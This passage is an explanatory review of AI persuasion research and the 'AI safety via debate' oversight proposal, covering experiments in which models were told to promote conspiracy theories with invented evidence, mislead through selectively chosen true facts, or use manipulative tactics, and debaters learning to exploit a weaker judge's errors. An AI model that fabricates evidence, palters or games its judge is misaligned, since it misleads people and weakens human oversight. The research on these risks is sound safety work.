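# One-sided persuasion studies and adversarial debate as evidence about finding the truth

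## How does a one-sided persuasion study differ from a debate before a judge?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fluent arguments for almost any conclusion, including false ones. Researchers who worry about misinformation measure this ability with one-sided persuasion studies, in which a single persuader argues for an assigned conclusion and nobody argues against it. Researchers who work on supervising AI systems propose debate, a procedure in which two advocates, usually copies of the same model, argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is correct. The judge can be a person or an AI model, and usually knows less about the question than the advocates do. People disagree about how much we can learn about debate from the persuasion results.

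*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a one-sided persuasion study, describes an American participant who was unsure whether the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. The participant rated their confidence in this false claim at 49 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had one text conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the researchers had told to argue for the claim and allowed to invent evidence. Afterwards, the participant's confidence was 99. The change in stated belief from before persuasion to after it, here 50 points, is called the belief shift.

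Suppose the same participant, starting again at 49, met the claim in a debate, a version of the study that nobody ran. One copy of GPT-4o argues that the trails come from a spraying programme and cites an invented document. A second copy argues that the trails are ordinary condensation and that no such document exists. The first copy replies, perhaps with another invention, and the second disputes that too. Each reply to the opponent is called a rebuttal. The participant then decides which answer is true, and the researchers mark the verdict right or wrong. Judge accuracy is the share of correct verdicts over many questions.

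The real participant later heard the other side in a second GPT-4o conversation, which rebutted the false claims, and the participant's confidence fell to 10. This was a correction rather than a debate, because the researchers had already warned the participant about false information from the first model, and that model had no chance to answer.

### The 2018 proposal

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. This works only while people can tell a good output from a bad one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) addressed the case where an answer's flaws are too subtle for an unaided person to see. They suggested training AI systems to point out flaws in each other's answers and criticisms until the dispute reaches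 something a person can judge.

In the debate game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one line of argument, which two strong opponents chose because each thought it the best available, rather than every consideration about every destination. After training, users can skip the debate and take the answer.

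The case for debate rests on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. Irving and colleagues treated the premise as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. They hoped that, if the premise holds, the game has an equilibrium (a state in which neither debater gains by changing strategy alone) where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

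*AI Safety via Debate* gives a mathematical analogy for the difference between one advocate and two. In it, a fast checking program *H* takes the place of the judge. Working alone, the program can settle a question *q* only by computing *H(q)*. With a single advocate supplying evidence *x*, it can settle questions of the form ∃*x* *H(q, x)*, meaning that some piece of evidence passes the check. Adding an opponent changes the formula to ∃*x* ∀*y* *H(q, x, y)*, meaning that some piece of evidence passes the check against every possible reply *y*. As the number of turns grows, the game can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

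For example, suppose a debater states how many prime numbers lie below 2^100, a total no judge could check. The debater must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and if the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too. The opponent points to the false count, the debater splits that half again, and after about a hundred rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test. This result assumes perfect play and a judge who applies the final check correctly, and nobody has proved that people arguing in ordinary language meet either condition.

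In the paper's one completed experiment, which was modest, an image classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing them. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The players could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, so the experiment tested the selective use of real evidence but not fabrication, which GPT-4o used on the chemtrails participant.

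In the debate game proposed in 2018, agents choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to lie. Later experimenters usually assign the two sides instead, as Irving and colleagues did with the digits, because that guarantees a false answer for the judge to catch.

Training a model this way takes far more verdicts than people have time to give. Irving and colleagues planned to train a separate model to predict human verdicts and score most of the debates. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so the predictor could be weaker than the debaters. Beth Barnes, who had run debates between human players at OpenAI, described the same plan on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021). She added that a verdict is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side raised the relevant criticisms.

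Many later experiments use a weaker AI model as the judge from the start. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) use one as a cheap stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use the weaker model's verdict as the reward label in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how developers might argue that a system is safe, still lists good human input among its conditions.

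### What the two sides argue

Sceptics argue that a debate judge has the same weaknesses as a participant in a persuasion study. Costello and colleagues concluded that people cannot check a model's facts during a conversation. If so, a judge cannot tell which of two models is inventing facts, and an opponent's objection is one more claim the judge cannot check. An advocate can also mislead without inventing anything. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it still raised belief in conspiracies somewhat by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. On this view, training would make the problem worse because it rewards whatever wins.

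The proposal's supporters have conceded parts of this. Irving and colleagues worried that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, and that training an AI to be convincing sounds like training it to deceive. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a report on training models through debate before an AI judge, similarly acknowledges that, with current models, debaters will learn to exploit the judge's errors unless developers restrict what they may do.

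Evidence from a two-sided format strengthens the sceptics' case. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people AI-written debates over who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an anchoring first impression. The rewriting moved verdicts toward the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

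So rhetoric can sway judges even when an opponent is present. It is harder to tell from this experiment how much the opponent protects them, because Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged. The opponent's rebuttal answered the plain version of the argument and could not point out the jargon or fallacy that the judge had just read. The researchers also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the 8.6-point figure excludes rhetoric that swayed none of them.

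Defenders of debate answer that a persuasion study measures how persuasive one advocate can be when nobody argues the other side. A debate's verdict depends on which of two advocates does better, so an advocate who is very convincing alone can still lose. Akbir Khan, a debate researcher, gave an example in an online exchange. A model can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is a ratio of whole numbers, and another that it is not. A non-expert may well accept either argument when shown it alone, but one who sees both has to choose between them, and comparing them exposes the error. The opponent is also a copy of the same model, so it has roughly the same knowledge as the dishonest debater and can spot a fabrication that the judge would miss.

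On this view, strong one-sided persuasion is a reason to want debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) starts with the persuasiveness of chatbots in private conversation, goes on to doubts about human oversight, and then proposes debate as a remedy. Barnes told Filan that if people do not lean even slightly toward the truth when the debaters are evenly matched, the prospects for human supervision are poor under any scheme.

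Much of the disagreement is about whether an objection gives the judge something to check. "That document does not exist" helps little if the judge cannot look for the document, but an objection that a quotation is missing from its source could settle the matter if the judge can read the source.

### Consultancy, the link between the two literatures

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with a one-advocate condition called consultancy. The judge had to answer a hard question about a science-fiction story without reading it. An expert who had read the story argued for one of two answers, with an even chance that it was the wrong one, and could show the judge short verified quotations. The judge asked questions and decided when to end the exchange. The researchers meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person rates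 a source that knows more than they do and may be misleading them.

Consultancy is in effect a persuasion study with a judge and a known answer. A consultant with the false answer does the job of the model that promoted chemtrails, and a consultant with the true answer does the job of one that debunks them. What it adds is a score, and the score has a useful property. Let *t* be the share of sessions in which the judge accepts a consultant who defends the truth, and *f* the share in which the judge accepts one who defends the falsehood. When each kind makes up half the sessions,

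judge accuracy = ½*t* + ½(1 − *f*) = ½ + ½(*t* − *f*).

If a consultant always persuades the judge, whether arguing for the true answer (*t* = 1) or the false one (*f* = 1), the judge's accuracy is 50%. Accuracy rises above that only with the truth advantage, *t* − *f*, which is how much more often an advocate of the true answer succeeds than an equally able advocate of the false one. Judges in the Michael experiment were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The consultancy figure implies a truth advantage of about 48 points even with no opponent present. A study that reports only how often people accept a falsehood measures *f* but not *t*.

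In assigned consultancy, the experimenter picks the answer the advocate must defend, usually the false one half the time. In open consultancy, the advocate defends the answer it chose itself. Kenton and colleagues think the assigned version is probably an easy baseline for debate to beat. Elasky and colleagues use the open version and compare it with a design that has a critic, a second model that assesses the first model's answer and is free to agree with it.

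The designs differ in much more than the number of advocates.

| | One-sided study: Costello and colleagues | Consultancy: Michael and colleagues | Debate: Michael and colleagues | Debate: Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | None | None | Second expert | Second AI advocate |
| Reply | Only a later correction | None | Every round after the opening | One rebuttal turn each |
| Judge's task | Chat, then rate a belief | Pick one of two answers | Pick one of two answers | Pick the guilty suspect |
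| Pay | No accuracy bonus listed | Hourly, plus a leaderboard for accuracy | Hourly, plus a leaderboard for accuracy | $4.50, plus $0.50 if correct |
| Time | Up to ten messages; median 5 to 10 minutes | Judge stops at will; each extra round lowers the score | Judge stops at will; each extra round lowers the score | About 15 minutes, six fixed turns |
| Questions | Yes, in open chat | Yes | Yes, to both experts | No |
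| Known answer | Not required; a fact-check rated 91% of the claims false | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Belief shift | Judge accuracy | Judge accuracy | Movement of verdicts toward the manipulated side |

### Belief shift and judge accuracy

Equal shifts in belief can have different effects on the accuracy of verdicts. If a claim is false and any belief above 50 counts as a verdict that it is true, a persuader who moves someone from 30 to 45 leaves the verdict correct, while one who moves someone from 45 to 60 makes it wrong. Both shifts are 15 points. A study of a hundred people like the first would find the same persuasive effect as a study of a hundred like the second, but accuracy would stay at 100% in the first study and fall to zero in the second.

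Two nearly equal belief shifts can therefore have quite different effects on a judge's accuracy, depending on where the judge's belief starts. Costello and colleagues admitted only people whose initial belief lay between 25 and 75, and in their first experiment the average was about 55, slightly on the side of the conspiracy. The model that argued for the conspiracy raised belief by 13.6 points, and the model that argued against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. For someone who began at 55, the first shift raises belief to about 69 and the verdict stays wrong, while the second lowers it to about 43 and the verdict becomes correct.

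Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in confidence that leave the verdict the same. A judge whose confidence in the true answer drops from 95% to 55% still counts as correct, although a little more persuasion could change the verdict. Michael and colleagues therefore scored judges on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, so a judge who lost confidence in it scored lower even if the verdict didn't change. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked each judge for a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, both before and after the debate. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and the two sets of answers let the researchers separate judges who changed sides from those who only became more or less sure.

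## How far do AI models move unopposed audiences toward false conclusions?

The chemtrails participant was an extreme case. Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults in all. In the first, only 7% of those who heard the case for a conspiracy theory moved 40 points or more toward it.

Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and wrote down why they partly believed and partly doubted it. An AI model restated the theory in one sentence, which the participant rated. The participant then talked to a model randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Apart from which side to argue, the instructions were the same. The model was to build the most compelling case it could, argue as a confident expert, persist if the person changed the subject, and invent evidence if that helped. The conversation opened with the participant's written reasons,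 so the model could address them from the start.

In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o they had retrained to remove its safeguards. On average, it moved people about as far toward the conspiracy theory as away from it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the average shifts runs from 4.0 points in favour of the conspiracy to 1.0 point in favour of the debunking, so any advantage for the debunking was probably no larger than about a point.

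Arguing against the theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, over twice the share moved by arguing for it, a difference the averages don't show. Anyone who starts between 25 and 75 and moves that far must end on the persuader's side of 50, so shifts this large are the most likely to change a verdict. The researchers noticed this pattern only when they went back over the full distribution of results, but it recurred in their later experiments.

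On average, participants rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information. They rated the two models as about equally unbiased, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the misleading one. This may be partly because people had picked theories they half believed, so the debunking model had to contradict them. People who trusted AI more at the start changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

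The other experiments varied the model and its instructions. The last column of the table gives the share of the model's supporting claims that an AI fact-checker with web access scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

| Model | Belief change when arguing for the theory | Belief change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
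| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, standard, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o's standard safeguards made almost no difference. The model tried to promote the conspiracy in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the version without them. In the fourth experiment, which used newer models with their normal safeguards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the one exception. It followed the instruction to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead. Among people assigned to hear GPT-5.2 make the case for the theory, belief in it fell by 14 points. The results for the other three models suggest that these people would have had little resistance of their own if GPT-5.2 had followed the instruction.

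In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to publish it. Here the truth did have an advantage. After participants heard the case against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. After they heard the case for the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

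The gap remained even among people whose private belief had not moved toward the model's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. A judge who must sign a verdict may take similar care, but the experiment did not test that. The posts were also hypothetical, because the researchers did not want anyone to publish conspiracy theories.

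### The correction phase

Everyone who had talked to a model promoting a conspiracy theory went through a correction before leaving the study. They read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information and had to confirm that they understood they had probably seen false claims. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o. The researchers gave it the whole earlier conversation and the first model's instructions, and told it to identify and rebut each false claim.

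In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points from its level after the persuasion, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. False beliefs that a model had created a few minutes earlier were therefore easy to remove, at least briefly. The researchers took the last rating immediately after the correction, so we don't know how long its effect lasted.

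These figures poorly predict what an opponent could achieve in a debate, because the notice identified the misleading side in advance, the correction came last, and the first model could not respond to the correction. Participants gave their next rating only after both the notice and the conversation, so the 19.2 points combine the effect of hearing the false claims rebutted with the effect of learning from the researchers that the source was unreliable.

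People who received the correction were also more inclined to believe the theory than people who heard only the case against it. By subtraction, the gap was about 6 points in the first experiment and nearly 10 with standard GPT-4o. Some of the false case's effect may have persisted after the correction. The gap may also have arisen because the correcting model answered particular false claims and did not try to build the best case against the theory.

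In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave everyone the second conversation, including people whom the first model had argued out of their theory. Those people's belief in the theory did not go back up. So a second conversation doesn't simply undo the first, which is some evidence that the content of the rebuttals mattered.

### Misleading with true statements

The third experiment repeated the second with a simple safeguard: the researchers told standard GPT-4o that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in the case for the conspiracy fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average rise in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. The case against the conspiracy remained almost as persuasive as before.

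Part of that drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory as instructed, and often argued against it while laying out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, where the model did argue for the conspiracy using mostly accurate claims, it kept 64% of the persuasive effect it had when it was free to lie. Among conversations in which the model would have followed either instruction, debunking had a 3.1-point advantage (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 6.1). This small advantage for the truth comes from an exploratory analysis.

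Psychologists use the term "paltering" for creating a false impression with true statements. Suppose a model told the chemtrails participant that governments have paid for aircraft to seed clouds, that inventors hold patents on spraying particles into the atmosphere, and that some aircraft trails last for hours while others vanish in seconds. Each statement is true and would pass a fact-check on its own, but the listener could still come away believing in a secret spraying programme. The statements mislead because of what they leave out, such as the fact that humidity determines how long a trail lasts.

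Costello and colleagues describe this as a gap between local truth, the accuracy of each claim, and global truth, the accuracy of the conclusion the claims support. They found signs of this gap even when the model was free to lie. In each of the first three experiments, they picked out the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the highest average accuracy. Belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in these conversations, close to the average for all conversations in each experiment.

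Checking claims one by one can't catch a misleading omission, because no single claim is wrong. Someone has to know what the speaker left out and say so, and a one-sided study doesn't include anyone to do that.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

If a misleading argument can persuade mostly through accurate claims, it is unclear how much false ones add. A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), gives a partial answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for an assigned position, and the researchers measured people's agreement with it afterwards against that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. They also checked 466,769 factual claims the models made.

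The number of checkable claims in a conversation was the best predictor of persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 percentage points of persuasion. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best of the eight persuasive strategies the researchers tried, which included storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Models given that instruction were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

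Overall, the fact-checkers rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

- With the instruction to supply facts and evidence, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.
- That version was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and about 12.5 points fewer of its claims were accurate.
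- The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade the listener most, then had it choose among at least 12 candidates at each turn. For openly available models this added 2.3 points of persuasion and removed 2.2 points of accuracy.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an average effect of 15.9 points when they combined the most persuasive settings, with 30% of claims inaccurate. Across all conditions, the average effect was 9.4 points, and 16% of claims were inaccurate on average.

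The evidence suggests that the models did not become more persuasive by lying more. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims than it did under the ordinary instruction to supply facts, but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product. Listeners respond to the number of claims, and a model that tries to make as many as possible gets more of them wrong.

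The fabrication test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The conspiracy experiments are a better test of whether lying has an effect, and their results are mixed. Gemini's false claims were more than twice as common as Claude's, but Gemini raised belief less. However, removing GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence reduced its effect by about a third even when it still argued for the conspiracy, while the number of substantive claims per conversation hardly changed.

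Differences in topic may explain the two sets of results. On most political issues, each side has plenty of accurate facts, so a persuader gains little by inventing more. Someone arguing for a false conspiracy theory runs out of accurate facts sooner and can invent claims to fill the gap. On this reading, false claims persuade about as well as true ones, and they are useful to a dishonest advocate because they are always available. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, and nobody has tested it directly.

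### Expert persuaders and other settings

The number of claims also seems to explain why AI now outperforms skilled people at persuasion in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders, including professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, some of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters and 5.9 more than the canvassers.

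The researchers then limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half, which matched the debaters' pace. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI lost its lead over debaters who had received further coaching.

Listeners were poor at noticing inaccuracy. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. This is the strongest support for the sceptics' view that a person in mid-conversation can't tell which facts are real. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, an initial AI effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

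In the experiments, no AI model argued against a debater in front of the same listener, even though the paper's introduction describes elections and policy disputes as contests of persuasion. Each listener talked to one persuader at a time, so the results show whether the AI models or the debaters persuade better when unopposed.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined how far such results depend on the setting. They recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro. The control group read cards that were also biased toward one option, so the study measured the effect of conversation beyond that of one-sided reading. This added effect was largest in finance and smallest in health. In one health comparison, the cards strengthened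 people's existing preference more than the model did.

Some participants talked to a version of the model instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a version that had the same hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive. Akbulut and colleagues checked only the policy conversations for these tactics, and found them in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions did about equally well on most measures of belief and behaviour, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. As with false claims, a tactic that looks dangerous in the transcript was not necessarily what persuaded people.

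### Questions with a known answer

Political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, and neither can opinions about the funds and supplements in the DeepMind study, which the researchers made up. To test whether persuasion makes people less accurate, researchers need to ask questions with known answers and assign the persuader to argue for the truth about as often as for the falsehood.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with two-option puzzles in science, logic and probability. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, which was in fact GPT-4.5 arguing for an assigned answer. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. The main test was the fifth conversation, in which the adviser always argued against the student's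 original answer to a question the student had felt very unsure about.

The adviser won that argument 79% of the time. It won 76% of the time when defending the truth and 82% when defending the falsehood, a difference that was not statistically significant. With these rates as *t* and *f*, the formula for judge accuracy gives ½ + ½(0.76 − 0.82), or 47%, which is the accuracy the students ended with, down from 51% before the conversation. Talking to the adviser taught them nothing about which answer was right, but it raised their average confidence on this question from 21% to 76%. An AI arguing for wrong answers has also made quiz-takers less accurate when they were working for a reward.

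By contrast, the implied truth advantage in Michael and colleagues' consultancies was about 48 points. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify a single cause of the gap. Michael's judges could see verified quotations from the story and keep asking questions, while the students' conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average and gave them no evidence beyond what the adviser said.

Prior confidence is another possible explanation. The students' first conversation was about a question they felt very sure about, and the adviser won 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 61% when arguing for the falsehood. That gap could be due to chance, but across four experiments Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage only when people began very confident.

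Participants also needed outside feedback to learn whom to trust. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the consistently wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time, and the accurate one did no better, at 38%. Even students who had just watched an adviser get all four questions wrong gave in to it on the fifth 61% of the time. They could tell it was often wrong but thought honest error about as likely as deliberate deception.

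Bozdag and colleagues reported in August 2026 that AI models also give up correct answers after a single targeted argument. This matters for debate because many experiments use an AI model as the judge.

### What these designs can and cannot measure

A capable model can therefore move an uncertain person a long way toward a false conclusion in a few minutes, and that person will seldom notice which of its claims are false. Several teams have found this with different models and topics. In the terms used for judge accuracy, *f* can be high. The experiments that also measured *t*, or something close to it, mostly found it about as high as *f* when listeners began unsure.

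None of these studies measures how either number changes when an opponent is present before the listener decides. The evidence on claim counts shows why the effect is hard to predict. Much of the AI's lead over human experts came from making more claims than they could, and two copies of the same model would be equally able to do this. But an opponent with the same word limit could hardly rebut 37 claims one by one, so it would have to pick a few and persuade the judge that those were the ones that mattered.

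The persuaders in these experiments also had no reason to prepare for a reply. A model can invent a document at no risk if nobody will contradict it. A model preparing for a well-informed opponent's reply might avoid inventions and rely on true but misleading facts, or it might invent things that are harder to disprove. Transcripts of unopposed persuasion can't show which it would do.

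## What do experiments find when people hear both sides instead of one?

Researchers compared hearing one side with hearing both for decades before anyone proposed debate between AI systems. This work includes three designs that people often confuse. In some experiments, a single speaker mentions the opposing arguments. This design is the least like debate, because the speaker has no opponent. In others, the audience gets a separate case for each side, usually written by the researchers and with no rebuttal. A few experiments come closest to debate because they use rival speakers who want opposite verdicts and choose what to say.

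### One speaker who mentions the other side

In a two-sided message, a single speaker brings up the opposing arguments. The message is refutational if the speaker answers them and nonrefutational if the speaker only mentions them. For example, a message from a model promoting the chemtrail theory would be refutational if it mentioned that scientists attribute long-lasting trails to humidity and then argued that humidity cannot explain the pattern.

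In 1999 Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, published a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of experiments that compared two-sided messages with one-sided ones. A later essay, *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), gives the averages. Two-sided messages that refuted the opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages (a correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies). Two-sided messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided messages (−0.05 across 65 studies). If half of all listeners were persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that the message with refutation persuaded 54% of its audience and the one-sided message 46%.

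Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis ranked the three kinds of message in the same order. *Testing a model of message sidedness*, an experiment that used 17 messages to check an earlier review, also found this order.

In advertising, O'Keefe found that one-sided and two-sided messages did not differ significantly in persuasiveness, whether or not the two-sided messages refuted the opposing points. Few advertising studies had tested refutation, however. Advertisements that admitted a drawback without answering it did gain credibility. On other topics, refutation made speakers both more credible and more persuasive. The audience's education and starting opinion made little difference, although researchers had often expected them to matter.

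The effects also vary a lot from study to study. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed meta-analyses of 30 choices a persuader can make, such as whether to use humour or tell a story. The average correlation for one-sided versus two-sided messages was −0.002, the closest to zero of the 30, across 107 comparisons with 20,111 participants. They pooled refutational and nonrefutational two-sided messages, so opposite effects partly cancelled out.

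Their 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new study of the same kind would probably fall, ran from −0.277 to 0.273. On the scale used above, the two-sided message might persuade 64% against the one-sided message's 36% in one study, and the reverse in the next. The mix of two kinds of message explains only some of that spread, because their average effects differ by only 0.13. Wide intervals were normal in this research. For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included effects in both directions.

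These figures measure persuasion, not truth. An advocate of a false answer can also refute objections, and can pick the weakest ones. If refutation helps honest and dishonest advocates equally, the acceptance rates *t* and *f* rise together and judge accuracy stays the same.

Strong arguments generally persuade more than weak ones, and *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* describes many studies in which the gap widened when listeners thought harder about the message, for example because the topic affected them personally. If true answers tend to have better arguments available, the truth should have a larger advantage when the judge is attentive. But these studies defined strong arguments by features such as good evidence and sound reasoning, and a model that misleads with accurate facts can also supply evidence that looks good.

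The same essay reports that messages with more complete supporting arguments were more persuasive across 18 studies (a correlation of 0.14), and messages that named their sources were more persuasive across 13 (0.07). On average, spelling out the case helped more than it hurt, even though each added premise may give listeners something else to reject. It could hurt more than it helps in a debate, where an opponent is looking for a premise to attack.

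### A separate case for each side

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (1996), Brenner, Koehler and Tversky tested whether people who have heard only one side of a dispute can allow for the other. They used simplified versions of six real legal cases: two civil, two criminal and two over child custody.

In one of the civil cases, a union representative named David Thornton visited a drugstore to talk to employees on the shop floor, as the store had let him do for three years. A manager told him he would be arrested unless he met them in a back room or left. Thornton refused, and the police took him away in handcuffs. After the charges were dropped, he sued for false arrest. His side argued that the store had only wanted to intimidate him. The store's side argued that the union contract allowed the store to keep him off the floor, and that his visits had been taking up too much time.

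Everyone read a neutral background paragraph. The researchers randomly chose some participants to be jurors, who read both sides' arguments and voted for one side. The other participants read only the plaintiff's argument, only the defendant's, or neither, depending on the case. The arguments contained no facts beyond those in the background, and neither referred to the other.

The task was then to estimate how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. Participants also gave a range that they felt 90% sure contained the true number, so a narrower range meant more confidence. The instructions repeatedly told those with partial information that the jurors had read both sides. The first experiment, with 137 students, produced these averages:

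| | Background only | Plaintiff's case only | Defendant's case only | Both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | 10.3 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Width of the 90% range, in votes | 10.8 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| Average error, in percentage points of the vote | 21 | 22 | 18 | 18 |

People who had read one side leaned toward it, even though they knew that there was another side and that theirs had been assigned at random. They were also slightly more confident than the jurors, who had read both sides, when they should have been less confident. Their predicted ranges were narrower, averaging 10.4 votes against the jurors' 11.1. Brenner and colleagues' explanation is that a single case is coherent, while two opposed cases make the reader aware of how uncertain the outcome is.

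The evidence that people who saw only one side were less accurate is weaker. Those who saw only the plaintiff's case made larger errors than the jurors, who saw both sides, but those who saw only the defendant's case did just as well as the jurors. People who read only the background had about the same average error as those who saw only the plaintiff's case, so the plaintiff's case seems to have added nothing useful.

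A third experiment replaced the written arguments with videos of actors playing lawyers, in which each side spoke for nearly four minutes. The 203 students who watched showed a larger bias. Those who heard only the plaintiff's lawyer expected 12.6 votes for the plaintiff, those who heard only the defendant's expected 7.7, and those who heard both expected 9.9. Students who heard one side were again more confident than those who heard both. Their average error was 24 percentage points, compared with 22 for those who heard both, but the difference was not statistically significant.

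These experiments measured how accurately people predicted a vote, not whether they worked out who was legally right. The jurors also had a built-in advantage, because they were predicting the votes of people who had read the same material. So the experiments show that people don't correct enough for a missing side, but they don't test whether hearing both sides leads to truer verdicts.

The bias was greatest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, and small when one side's arguments were much stronger. If these results carry over to debate, they suggest that a second advocate would change judgments most on close questions.

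In the fourth experiment, a single question reduced the bias from reading only one side. Everyone read one side of each case, but before giving their estimates, half the participants rated whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. The average gap between the estimates of people who read the plaintiff's side and those who read the defendant's was 7.1 votes without the question and 2.7 with it. People expected the missing side to be only slightly weaker than the one they had read. They seem to have gone wrong mainly because they didn't think about the other side until asked.

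An opponent may therefore help partly by making the judge consider the other answer at all, and a simple question could have some of the same effect in a consultancy. But the missing legal arguments were easy to guess from the background. When the judge can't see the evidence, as in Michael and colleagues' consultancies about a story the judge hadn't read, the judge can try to imagine the other side's case and still not know what it contains.

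### Competing frames and false balance

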